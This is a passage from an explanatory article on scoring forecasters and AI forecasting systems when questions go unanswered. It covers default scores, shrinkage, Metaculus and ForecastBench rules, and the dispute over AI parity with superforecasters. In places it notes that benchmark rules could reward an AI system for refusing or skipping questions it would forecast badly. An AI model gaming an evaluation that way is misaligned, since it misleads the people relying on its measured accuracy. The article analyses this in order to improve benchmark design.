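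Specialists also distort the difficulty estimates for everyone else. Suppose ten people of equal overall ability answer a question, and those who know the subject score 0.20 while the others score 0.28. If nine of them know the subject, the average is 0.208, and the one outsider looks 0.072 worse than average. If only one knows it, the average is 0.272, and each outsider looks 0.008 worse. Outsiders therefore look better if they skip questions that attract experts, as with Peer scores.

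With enough data, an evaluator can look for this problem by checking whether a person consistently scores better than the model predicts in some subjects and worse in others. An item response model with a single ability can't represent this pattern, because it gives the better of two forecasters an advantage on every question, though the size of that advantage can vary. Merkle and colleagues suggest models with several abilities, for instance one for long-range forecasts and another for knowledge of a subject, but warn that each added ability makes the model harder to fit.

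### How much market difficulty passes through to forecasters

ForecastBench's market adjustment relies on a similar assumption, which Dominus tested in August 2026 on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. The adjustment subtracts the market's squared error in full. That is fair only if questions that are harder for the market are harder for forecasters by the same amount. Dominus estimated the relationship by dividing the covariance between forecasters' Brier scores and the market's squared errors by the variance of the market's squared errors:

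0.0147 ÷ 0.0218 = 0.674.

When the market's squared error is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's Brier score is only 0.067 higher. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, which makes the forecaster look 0.033 better on the harder question. If one average forecaster's questions had a mean market error of 0.12 and another's had 0.05, the first would appear about 0.023 better despite being equally skilled. That gap is larger than the superforecasters' margin over the market, which is 0.017.

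Dominus concludes that forecasters close about a third of the gap on questions that are hard for the market, but part of that is arithmetic. The figure is 0 for someone who always answers 50%, because they score 0.25 whatever the market price is, and 1 for someone who submits exactly the price used in the adjustment. The market's squared error is largest when a confident price turns out to be wrong, and on those questions anyone less confident than the market has a smaller error, whether or not they knew anything about the question.

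Dominus's second check avoids this problem by grouping the questions by how close the price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and the best and worst groups differed by 0.035. This agrees with the first result, and it means that an average entrant who was free to choose could improve their adjusted score by answering only the most uncertain questions. Under a raw Brier score, they would instead benefit from answering the least uncertain ones.

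The bias is smaller for strong forecasters. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so the "average forecaster" in these results is weak. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or couldn't be told apart from it, the difference between groups was only 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changed their margin, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The bias probably matters more when comparing two middling AI systems that took part in different periods.

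Subtracting two-thirds of the market's error would remove the bias for the average forecaster, but not for people whose own figure is closer to 0 or 1. It is safer to compare forecasters within groups of questions with similar prices, then weight the groups the same way for everyone. Where there is no market, an evaluator can group questions by how uncertain the forecasters were collectively, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* does when it sorts questions into easy, medium and hard without looking at the outcomes. Neither grouping corrects for knowledge selection.

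## Giving skipped questions a score

The two-way model fills a forecaster's gaps with scores estimated from everyone else's results. Many organisers do something simpler and give each skipped question a default score, such as the score of a 50% forecast or the average score of the people who answered. Any default amounts to a guess about how the forecaster would have done. If the guess is wrong,

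error in the average = share of questions skipped × (default score − average score the forecaster would have got on them).

### What each default assumes

In the first section's example, two forecasters know the true probability of all 100 questions. One answers everything and expects an average Brier score of 0.144. The other answers 45 of the 50 easy questions and 5 of the 50 hard ones, and expects 0.067. If the organiser fills the second forecaster's 50 gaps with 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast, the average becomes

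(3.3375 + 50 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.158.

The selective forecaster now looks worse than an equally skilled rival. A score of 0.25 for each skipped question is too harsh, because the selective forecaster would have averaged 0.221 on those questions.

To compare this with other defaults, suppose the site has many other forecasters. Half of them forecast the true probability of every question, and the other half are always 20 percentage points too low, so the crowd's average forecast is 10 points too low.

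| Score for a skipped question | What it assumes about the forecaster | Selective forecaster's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the question is dropped) | As good on these questions as on the others | 0.067 |
| Score of the crowd's average forecast | Would have copied the crowd | 0.149 |
| Average of the other forecasters' scores | Typical of the site | 0.154 |
| Score of a 50% forecast | Knows nothing about the question | 0.158 |
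| Score of a baseline that always says 77.5% | Knows only how often the 100 events happen on average | 0.159 |
| Worst score anyone got on the question | As bad as the worst forecaster | 0.201 |
| Worst possible score (1) | Certain and wrong | 0.533 |

Every default in the table gives this forecaster a worse score than they would have earned by answering all the questions, because they would have done well on the ones they skipped. But suppose they had skipped those questions because they knew little about them, and would have been off by 20 points on each. Their average over all 100 questions would then have been 0.164, and every default except the last two would give them a better score than that. The organiser sees the same 50 answers in both cases, so no default can be right for both.

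Scoring a skipped question with the crowd's score gives people different incentives from scoring it with the average of the others' scores. Copying the crowd's forecast beats that average, here by 0.01 a question. If skipped questions receive the average, anyone who can see the crowd's forecast does better to copy it than to skip. Copying has no advantage over skipping if skipped questions receive the crowd's score.

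Harsh default scores encourage careless answers. If a skipped question receives the worst score anyone got, a person who knows nothing about one of the hard questions expects a Brier score of 0.25 from answering 50% and 0.36 from skipping. Such answers make the crowd's forecast less accurate. If half the people answering a question know that the true probability is 90% and the other half answer 50% to avoid a penalty, the average falls to 70% and its expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

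Giving a skipped question a baseline's score is a milder penalty. When a time series model crashes or runs out of time on a task, *fev-bench* gives it the error of Seasonal Naive, a simple method that repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. A model that cuts the baseline's error by 30% on 90 tasks and crashes on the other ten gets an overall improvement of 27%. Under this rule, a model scores better by crashing on any task where it would have done worse than the baseline.

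### Filling the gaps in Covid-19 forecasts

The scoringutils guide applies three default ways of scoring missing forecasts to the European Covid-19 models. UMass-MechBayes forecast deaths but never cases, and EpiNow2 missed nine forecasts of deaths. The ensemble and the baseline had no gaps, so their average errors stay at 8,993 and 14,321 under all three defaults.

| How the guide treats the gaps | UMass-MechBayes | EpiNow2 |
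|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 53 | 10,827 |
| Mean score of the models that did forecast | 11,236 | 10,450 |
| Baseline's score | 14,268 | 10,453 |
| Worst score of any model | 15,390 | 10,453 |

Before its skipped questions are given scores, UMass-MechBayes appears 170 times as accurate as the ensemble. Afterward, it appears between 25% and 71% less accurate, depending on the filling method. With worst-score filling it also falls behind the baseline, although its error on deaths was about a third of the baseline's. Its 128 real scores contribute only 26 points to each filled average. The rest comes from guesses about how it would have forecast cases, which its makers never tried to do.

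The guide distinguishes models that don't cover a subject from models that miss a deadline, and suggests that comparing models only on shared targets can suit the first situation. Filling in a score makes more sense in the second, where the model was supposed to produce a forecast and its other forecasts are a reasonable indication of the missing one. The guide recommends a baseline's score as a reasonable default if a suitable baseline exists, but adds that researchers still need to work out how to choose one. The software marks every filled score, so an analyst can report how much of an average comes from actual forecasts.

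For EpiNow2, the three defaults give almost the same result because it had only nine gaps. Its average improves from 10,827 to 10,453 even when the guide fills those gaps with the worst scores. All nine were forecasts of deaths, where the worst scores averaged only about 177, far below the usual error on cases. A worst-score default is therefore not always a penalty when an average mixes quantities of very different sizes.

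The guide's approach comes from *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024), which dealt with smaller gaps in the American data. The paper uses ten models that had each submitted more than 90% of the 21,800 possible forecasts of Covid-19 deaths (50 states, four horizons and 109 weeks), and treats the missing forecasts in three ways. The table shows the average weighted interval score (lower is better) of the three leading models.

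| Treatment of gaps | BPagano-RtDriven (100% submitted) | Karlen-pypm (93.6%) | GT-DeepCOVID (95.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40.2 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| Average score on the same target | 40.2 | 35.5 | 39.0 |
| Worst score on the same target | 40.2 | 41.2 | 42.8 |

BPagano-RtDriven moves from third place to first with no change in its forecasts. So the choice of default can change which model ranks first, even when every model has submitted more than 90% of its forecasts.

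Karlen-pypm's average rises from 33.1 to 35.5 when its 1,400 missing forecasts are given the other models' average scores. Those models must therefore have averaged about 71 on the missing targets, which is more than any of the ten models averaged on the forecasts it made. Leaving out such hard targets makes Karlen-pypm look better than it should. But to lose its lead over BPagano-RtDriven, it would have had to average about 145 on them, about twice the other models' average. Worst-score filling gives it about 160. Unless there is some reason to think it would have done that badly, Karlen-pypm was probably more accurate than BPagano-RtDriven.

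Kim and colleagues put the worst-score results in the main paper and call that approach the most conservative. It is conservative in scoring models that skipped questions, but it favors a model that answered every question. Analysts can avoid relying on one default score by reporting the break-even score, here 145, and letting readers judge whether it is plausible.

### Filling in forecasts instead of scores

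Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much each model adds to an ensemble, rather than how accurate the model is. Their simpler method scores the ensemble with and without the model and takes the difference. Their other method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages that difference over every possible group of the remaining models.

An inaccurate model can still improve an average of forecasts. If two models forecast 10 deaths too few and a third forecasts 15 too many, the third has the largest error, but the average of all three is only about 2 too low, compared with 10 too low without it. Similarly, in Massachusetts in the week ending December 25, 2021, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the least accurate of nine models but contributed the most, because only its forecast was too high.

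So a skipped question can hurt the crowd's forecast more, or less, than any default score would indicate. The absence of a forecaster who always agrees with everyone else hardly matters, but the absence of a lone dissenter may. Kim and colleagues warn that the Shapley measure is highly sensitive to missing forecasts and call for more work on guidelines for handling them.

An organiser who mainly wants a good combined forecast can fill in the missing *forecast* rather than its score. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by combining computer models of Covid-19 with people's forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Over six monthly surveys in 2021, the average person had not submitted 71% of the forecasts by the computer models' deadline, and the average computer model had not submitted 34%. Keeping only those who had answered everything would have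 excluded most of the people.

They therefore compared three rules. The strictest kept only forecasters with no gaps. The second, "spotty memory", allowed gaps in earlier surveys but not in the current one. The most lenient, "defer to the crowd", kept anyone who had ever made a forecast and estimated their missing forecasts from other forecasters' predictions for the same target.

If the organiser fills a gap with the crowd's average, the plain average doesn't change. If five people's forecasts average 30% and two absent colleagues are each given 30%, the average of all seven is still 30%. Filling gaps matters when the organiser gives some people more weight than others, because the organiser can then estimate the weights from incomplete records. McAndrew and colleagues note that it also brings forecasts closer together, which can make an ensemble more stable.

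For weekly cases, the best combination of rule and estimation method beat an ensemble of only computer models, with a p-value of about 0.04. But McAndrew and colleagues tried five estimation methods under two rules, on only six forecasts of cases, so one result at that level could easily be luck. The simplest version, with no filling and equal weights, had a smaller advantage that chance could explain (p = 0.14). For deaths, adding people's forecasts mostly didn't help. McAndrew and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

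### The Good Judgment Project's average

In the Good Judgment Project, a forecaster who skipped a question received the average Brier score of the others in the same experimental group. Mellers and colleagues explain that this gave people a reason to answer whenever they believed they knew more than the group's average forecaster. The question's difficulty didn't matter. Someone who expected to score 0.40 on a question gained by answering if the group would average 0.50, while someone who expected to score 0.05 did better to skip if the group would average 0.03. The best questions to answer were those on which other people were likely to be overconfident.

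The project used these filled scores in the feedback that forecasters saw, but left them out of its own analysis. Including them, the researchers write, "would simply have reduced differences among individuals". That would be true if everyone had answered the same share of the questions. A forecaster who answers a share s of the questions and beats the group by d on them beats it by s × d after filling. Suppose one person answers 40 of 200 questions and beats the group by 0.10, while another answers 180 and beats it by 0.04. Filling changes their margins to 0.02 and 0.036, which puts the second person ahead. People in the study answered between 13 and 199 questions, so filling could have reordered many of them.

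Neither ranking is clearly right. The first person may be a specialist who would have done no better than average on the skipped questions, which is the assumption behind the filled score, or a strong forecaster who skipped them for lack of time.

The rule also rewarded copying, as any default based on the others' average score does. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the tournament's first year, some participants worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts. These participants could have improved their scores by copying the average forecast on every question they would otherwise have skipped. But forecasters across the project answered an average of only 48 of the 85 questions that year, which suggests that most people didn't do this.

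Participants received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they forecast at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. This gave anyone short of 25 a reason to enter careless forecasts to reach the minimum. It probably affected few people, since participants answered about twice the minimum on average in the first year and more in the second.

An organiser can also fill in the days before a forecaster's first answer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which reanalysed the project's data, gave each forecaster the participants' median score for each day before they joined a question. This reduces the reward for waiting. In the earlier example, a skilled forecaster who answered throughout averaged 0.13, while an equally skilled latecomer scored 0.06. If the median score in the first half is 0.24, the latecomer now gets (0.24 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = 0.15, which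 is worse than the 0.13 for answering throughout. A weak forecaster who expected to score 0.30 in the first half still gains by waiting.

The same study required at least ten questions with a written explanation in a season, rather than filling in scores for questions a forecaster skipped entirely. Only 1,770 of the 3,533 seasonal records met this requirement.

### Metaculus's prizes and coverage

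Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for any time they have no forecast on a question. In its example, someone joins a five-day question on the second day and earns daily Baseline scores of −32, +49, +49 and +68. The missing first day counts as 0, so the five-day average is +27.

Scoring skipped questions as zero is harsher under the Baseline score, where a 50% forecast earns zero, than under the Peer score, where zero represents the average forecaster. The average Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +13 as of late 2023.

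Metaculus's tournaments originally rewarded coverage separately. The site added up a forecaster's Relative scores, which compare each forecast with the median of the others, and then calculated

Take = exp(Score) × Coverage,

where Coverage was the average share of each question's open time for which the person had a forecast. Each person's share of the prize money was their Take divided by the sum of everyone's Takes.

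| Forecaster | Score | Coverage | Take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the median on half the questions and skips the rest | 1 | 50% | 1.36 |
| Copies the median on every question from the start | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does slightly worse than the median on every question | −0.5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Answers nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

This formula rewarded people for taking part even if they added nothing or made the crowd worse. A careless answer was worthwhile whenever the gain in coverage outweighed the loss in score. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who had answered 10 from the start would raise their coverage from 20% to 22% by answering another. That would increase their Take unless the answer lowered their score by more than ln(22 ÷ 20) = 0.095 points. The incentive to answer carelessly was weaker for people who had answered more questions. For someone who had already answered 45,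 the limit was 0.022 points.

Metaculus can also give extra weight in its coverage calculation to the opening period, when it hides the crowd's forecast. If that period counts for 50%, someone who arrives after it can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the period was. This encourages people to forecast before they can copy the crowd. It could also encourage them to enter a rough guess and replace it with the crowd's forecast once that appears, unless the guess counts as heavily in their score as in their coverage.

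In March 2024, Metaculus replaced this formula with its current rule, which squares the sum of Peer scores and counts a skipped question as zero. The change removed the separate reward for coverage and most of the incentive to give careless answers.

Squaring restores some of the reward for answering more questions, but only for forecasters who are already doing well. A forecaster who earns +5 on each of 40 questions has a total of 200 and receives four times as much money as one who earns +5 on each of 20 and has a total of 100. Answering one more +5 question would raise the second forecaster's prize by about 10%. Copying a zero-scoring forecast across dozens of questions adds nothing. Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are closely related to others in the tournament, which makes it harder to gain repeatedly from one good insight or lucky guess.

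Both formulas reward risk-taking. Under the old one, a fair gamble of one point either way raised the expected Take by 54%, whatever the forecaster's Score, because the average of e and 1/e is 1.54. Under the new one, a fair gamble of g points raises the expected prize of someone with a total of T by g² ÷ T², if T is larger than g. The 60-point gamble in the earlier example raised the expected prize by about a third for someone with a total of 100, but it would raise it by only 0.4% for someone with 1,000, so the incentive fades as totals grow over a long tournament.

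The incentive to gamble remains strong for forecasters who are behind. A forecaster with a total of −30 gets no prize, so they lose nothing by gambling. Tournaments that end after June 1, 2025 also pay no prizes below $50, so a forecaster on course for $40 has a similar reason to gamble.

### Shrinking thin records

If a forecaster has answered fewer than 30 questions, Metaculus's site-wide Peer leaderboard divides their total score by 30, which is the same as adding scores of zero until they have 30. Someone who averages +30 over ten questions is listed at +10, while someone with the same average over 40 questions is listed at +30.

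Statisticians call the general method shrinkage. It pulls each forecaster's average towards the group's, and pulls hardest on short records:

adjusted average = (n × own average + k × group average) ÷ (n + k),

where n is the number of questions answered and k is the number of average results to add. A standard choice for k is the variance of a single score due to chance, divided by the variance of true skill between forecasters. If chance moves a single Brier score by about 0.2 and forecasters' true skill varies by about 0.03, k is 0.04 ÷ 0.0009, or about 44. A newcomer who has beaten the group by 0.10 over ten questions then gets an adjusted margin of 0.019. A veteran who has beaten it by 0.04 over 300 questions gets 0.035 and ranks higher.

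On a site with too many questions for anyone to answer them all, shrinkage keeps more of a forecaster's margin over the group's average than filling does. If a forecaster has answered 300 of 1,000 questions, filling the gaps with the group's average keeps 30% of that margin, whereas shrinkage keeps 87%. The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of skipped questions, because 300 answers are good evidence of skill however many other questions there were.

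But shrinkage corrects for luck, not for the choice of questions. Suppose the group's average Brier score is 0.15 and k is 44. The selective forecaster from the two-forecaster example, with 50 answers averaging 0.067, gets an adjusted average of 0.106. With 500 answers in the same proportions, the adjusted average is 0.073, which is further from the 0.144 they would get by answering everything. An organiser should therefore shrink a Peer score or a difficulty-adjusted score rather than a raw Brier score.

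Shrinkage also gives good and bad forecasters opposite incentives. Someone who beats the group gains by answering more, because their adjusted average moves closer to their real one. Someone who is worse than the group by 0.04 looks only 0.007 worse after ten questions and 0.035 worse after 300, so they benefit from stopping early. The organiser can reduce that incentive by shrinking towards a figure somewhat worse than the group's average, though good newcomers then start with worse scores than they deserve.

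## How AI forecasting benchmarks treat missing answers

People skip questions because they are busy, unsure or afraid of looking wrong, whereas AI systems usually miss them because of a technical failure. Benchmark organisers still have to decide how to score a missing answer, and when the leading systems are nearly tied, that decision can determine their ranking.

### Why an AI system's answer can be missing

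FutureEval, Metaculus's test of AI forecasters, includes a tournament that anyone's bot can enter. In spring 2026 it released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. A bot whose server or AI provider was down for those 90 minutes missed the question. *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, lists outages among the reasons that Metaculus's own bots missed questions. Outages have little to do with how hard a question is, so they barely bias a bot's average. But one provider's outage can stop every bot that relies on its models, and the bots still running then compete against an unusual set of rivals.

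Metaculus also lists badly formatted responses as a cause of missing forecasts, in which the model produces a forecast but the software can't read it. We expect this to happen more often on questions that need a probability distribution, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver, than on yes-or-no questions, which need only one number.

Metaculus's software rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's allowed range, so the bot gets no score instead of a very low one. People can't enter such forecasts on the website either, but Metaculus acknowledges that bots avoid the penalty for their very worst numeric forecasts. This could save a single bot hundreds of points, but it matters much less for a team whose distributions Metaculus averages. If nine members of a ten-bot team give the outcome the same probability and the tenth gives it none, the team's probability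 falls by a tenth, which changes its score on that question by 100 × ln(0.9) = −10.5 points.

A model can also refuse to answer because of its rules or training, regardless of what it knows. Refusals probably depend on a question's subject, so they aren't random. Published refusal rates for forecasting questions are hard to find. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, counts every missing forecast as a model error, and Metaculus doesn't list refusals as a separate cause of missing forecasts.

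Metaculus's figures give an upper limit on how many questions went unanswered because of refusals. Its 65 in-house bots, which mostly share one prompt but run different models, answered 307 of 327 questions on average, so they missed about 6% for all reasons combined. The twelve most accurate of these bots missed only 6 of their 3,564 chances to answer a scored question, or 0.2%, so the other 53 must have missed roughly 7%. Refusals could still be more common than these figures suggest, because each bot generally asks its model for five forecasts and combines them, and might still have submitted an answer if the model refused once or twice.

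On a benchmark that runs for years, the most common reason for a model's missing answers is that the questions closed before its release. Organisers usually adjust for question difficulty or compare models in pairs, since no default score could sensibly replace hundreds of missing answers.

A developer can also choose to leave questions unanswered, by entering late or by programming a bot to skip certain questions. Some tests outside forecasting now encourage skipping. For example, First Proof (2026), a trial of AI on research mathematics, introduced negative marks so that a blank scores higher than a wrong answer.

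### ForecastBench's rules

The original ForecastBench required every AI system to answer every question. It released 1,000 questions at a time and gave developers 24 hours to respond, which was too short for people to answer them by hand. When an answer was missing, Karger and colleagues filled in 50% for a dataset question and, for a market question, the crowd's forecast on the day answers were due.

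The benchmark's designers acknowledged that some people would find the market rule too generous. They chose it because they didn't want developers to gain an advantage just by copying prices from the market websites.

Under ForecastBench's 2024 rule, leaving market questions blank could score better than answering them. Dominus reports scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on market questions when their prompts left out the market price, and 68.1 when their prompts included it. Submitting the market's price on the due date, which the rule filled in for blank answers, would have scored 72.3 on the August 2026 pool of questions. A developer who left every market question blank could therefore have expected to beat both baseline scores. Nobody seems to have exploited this, since Karger and colleagues say the top models gave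 valid forecasts on every question.

ForecastBench now fills missing forecasts with 50% and lists only systems that have answered at least 95% of the questions. A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, while the market price on the due date had an average score of 0.077 in August 2026. A blank market question therefore scores about 0.17 worse than submitting that price. Leaving 5% of market questions blank would worsen a system's average by 0.0087, half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 margin over the market. Developers now have a strong reason to submit something, and they can fall back on the market price from ten days before the deadline, which the question files include.

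The 95% requirement stops developers from picking easy questions, but it also hides unreliable systems. A system that forecasts very well but crashes on 6% of questions doesn't appear on the leaderboard, so readers can't distinguish it from one that never entered.

### FutureEval's two rankings

For FutureEval's model leaderboard, Metaculus runs all the major AI models with one simple prompt on most of its open questions. It compares models' log scores on the questions they share, so missing answers are left out of the comparison. From these comparisons it derives a skill score, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set at 0. It counts only the forecasts a model makes in its first year, before its training data get too old.

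Dropping missing answers is fairly safe here because Metaculus runs every model, so no developer can choose the questions. It still favours a model that refuses questions on a subject it would have forecast badly. The leaderboard also leaves out specialised systems, which companies and hobbyists build by adding search, extra prompts and several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes this omission from a May 2026 Metaculus graph that showed AI still far behind professional forecasters.

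In its bot tournaments, Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their Peer scores when each question closes. A missed question counts as 0, the average entrant's score, so missing questions hurts above-average bots and helps below-average ones. The maker of nostreambot, which came 11th in spring 2026, once estimated that missing ten questions would lower a bot's total by about 150 points. Only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth that spring. A bot that usually scored −15 per question would have finished 150 points higher by missing ten.

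### How the rules compare

The table below sets these rules beside those of fev-bench and EnergyBench, the time series benchmarks from earlier sections.

Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts by three AI companies next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, but isn't in the table because it doesn't rank anyone. The group warns that the forecasts differ in coverage and date. The experts' median forecasts exist for only six main events, and the Metaculus figures are a snapshot from August 11. If the AI forecasts date from July, as the title suggests, the Metaculus crowd had access to more recent news.

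| Benchmark | What a missing answer gets | Who gains from a gap |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 rule, market questions | The crowd's forecast | Systems worse than the crowd |
| ForecastBench, current rule | A 50% forecast (and no listing below 95% coverage) | Systems that would have done worse than a 50% forecast |
| FutureEval model leaderboard | Nothing, as the question drops out | Models that would have done unusually badly on the question |
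| FutureEval bot tournaments | A Peer score of 0 | Bots that would have done worse than the average entrant |
| fev-bench | A simple baseline's error | Models worse than the baseline on that task |
| EnergyBench | Nothing, as the forecast drops out | Models that would have done unusually badly on the missing forecast |

### How participation changes a ranking

Metaculus also enters some of its bots in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which most participants are people. The Cup ranks by total score too. The table shows the best result by a Metaculus bot in three of the Cups, both among all participants and among the people who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

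| Cup | AI model | Rank among everyone | Rank among those who answered over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In summer 2025 the bot finished in the top 7% of the whole field but in the bottom third of the regulars, who answered more than 75% of the questions. Its rank is the same in both columns because all 36 people ahead of it were regulars. The 500 people who answered fewer questions all finished below the bot, though some may have been better forecasters who answered only a dozen.

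The bot's percentile rank among all participants also depends on how many casual participants sign up. Between the first and last rows, it rose from the top 7% to the top 3%, mainly because the field doubled. Among the regulars, it rose from the top 73% to the top 61%, a much smaller relative improvement.

Metaculus ranked the bots in its spring 2026 tournament by total score. It notes that two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus defends using totals on the grounds that those bots may just have been lucky.

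Luck is a weaker explanation for Preseen-Chestnut, which finished fifth. Its total and average imply that it answered 228 questions, averaging 18.3 points. The winner answered 288 and averaged 18.9. If Preseen-Chestnut had kept up its average on all 297 questions, it would have scored about 5,420 points, 20 fewer than the winner. The company behind it, Preseen, also had the second-placed bot.

Missing answers can also change how bots compare with people. Metaculus pays a group of strong forecasters, its Pro Forecasters, to answer some of the tournament's questions. In spring 2026 it ranked ten of them individually alongside the bots on 99 questions that both groups received. Nine of the ten finished above every bot, which Metaculus listed among its main findings.

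But this ranking also uses total scores. Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, yet its average score of 23.2 was the fifth highest and beat six of the ten professionals. On the 28 questions it missed, it would have needed to average about 10 points to finish above the top-ranked bot and about 13 to finish above the ninth professional. Both are well below its usual score, although with so few questions its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35. Whether it should be credited with its usual score on the missing questions depends on whether it crashed, joined late or skipped them on purpose, which the ranking doesn't show.

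### Matches between professionals and bots

Metaculus's main comparison avoids most of these problems by matching a team of bots with a team of professionals on the questions both forecast. It takes the median of each team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions and calculates

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

using the probabilities each team gave to what happened. A negative score means the professionals did better.

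Several design details guard against selection. Neither side sees the other's forecasts while a question is open. The professionals get three days, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides have much the same news. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on the other questions in the tournament. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would include some bots that had merely been lucky there, making the team look better than it is.

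If a team member misses a question, Metaculus combines the other members' forecasts. A team can therefore have a complete record even if every member missed some questions.

Metaculus says it chose the professionals' questions in late 2024 to be a little harder and more uncertain than the rest. In 2026 it picked them at random. Harder questions don't bias a matched comparison directly, but they give a skilled team more opportunity to outscore others.

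The last column of the table shows how many percentage points too high or too low the bots would have to be to get each score if the professionals correctly forecast 50% every time.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? | Equivalent error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 22 points |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 20 points |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 27 points |
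| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 29 points |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 8 points |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 4 points |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that individual bots had improved by the latest match. Only four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The trend isn't quite as sharp as it looks in the table, because the questions changed. The first two matches had only yes-or-no questions, while the later ones also included numerical and multiple-choice questions. The professionals' lead was usually larger on the newer types, which made the bots' decline in 2025 look steeper. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −11.3 in Q3 2024, −8.9 in Q4 2024, −14.8 in Q2 2025 and −2.5 in spring 2026, so they still closed most of the gap.

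A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two sides are equal. In spring 2026 the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4, and the lower end corresponds to an error of about 15 percentage points on a 50% question. If the true gap were 1.25 points and the scores stayed equally variable, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, eight times as many as it used, for that gap to reach significance.

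Matching also can't prevent luck in which questions the two sides share. In September 2024, partway through the first tournament, Metaculus compared each bot separately with the professionals' median. One of its own bots, mf-bot-3, ranked 40th among the bots but had the best head-to-head score against the professionals, about +7 a question. Part of the reason was a question about whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it a 1% chance, the median bot gave it 62%, and the song won, so the bot lost 383 points on the bot leaderboard. The professionals hadn't forecast that question, so it didn't affect the head-to-head score. If they had also given the song a 62% chance, the bot would have lost 413 points to them. It shared at most about 47 questions' worth of forecasts with the professionals, so that loss would have put it behind them. Metaculus attributed the difference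 between the two rankings mostly to noise.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench compares each new model with the same human benchmark, a group of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of 200 questions in July 2024 and took no part in later rounds.

Karger and colleagues first compared people and AI models directly, on the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the median of 500 members of the public. The newer AI models have answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison now depends on the difficulty adjustment.

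The superforecasters didn't answer every question either. The researchers assigned each of them 20 random questions, for a total of 780 forecasts, or about four per question. Halfway through the nine days, they could also see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer additional questions. The final average was eight forecasts per question, so roughly half of the human forecasts were on questions that the superforecasters had picked themselves. Experienced forecasters may well pick questions they know something about, so the human median could be a little better than it would have been with random assignment alone.

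In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no named system had done before. The Institute tested whether the overall scores could come from equally accurate forecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is small enough to rule out equal accuracy. The Institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

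Parity is harder to disprove because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions. On market questions, Dominus estimates that Cassi beat the market's price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.009. The errors are independent because the questions differ, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.012. The difference would have to reach 0.024 to be statistically significant, which is more than the superforecasters' margin over the market. On shared questions, some of the luck would affect both sides and cancel out.

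Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, replied about a week later in *Not So Fast* with specific objections. It said the Institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. It also said the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and revision are central to their usual method. The group stage in Karger and colleagues' study weakens the point about working alone, but half of a nine-day exercise is little time for teamwork.

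Good Judgment also objected to the questions. One of the Institute's sample market questions asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. In April, Good Judgment had pointed out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can build systems for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw the format in 2024.

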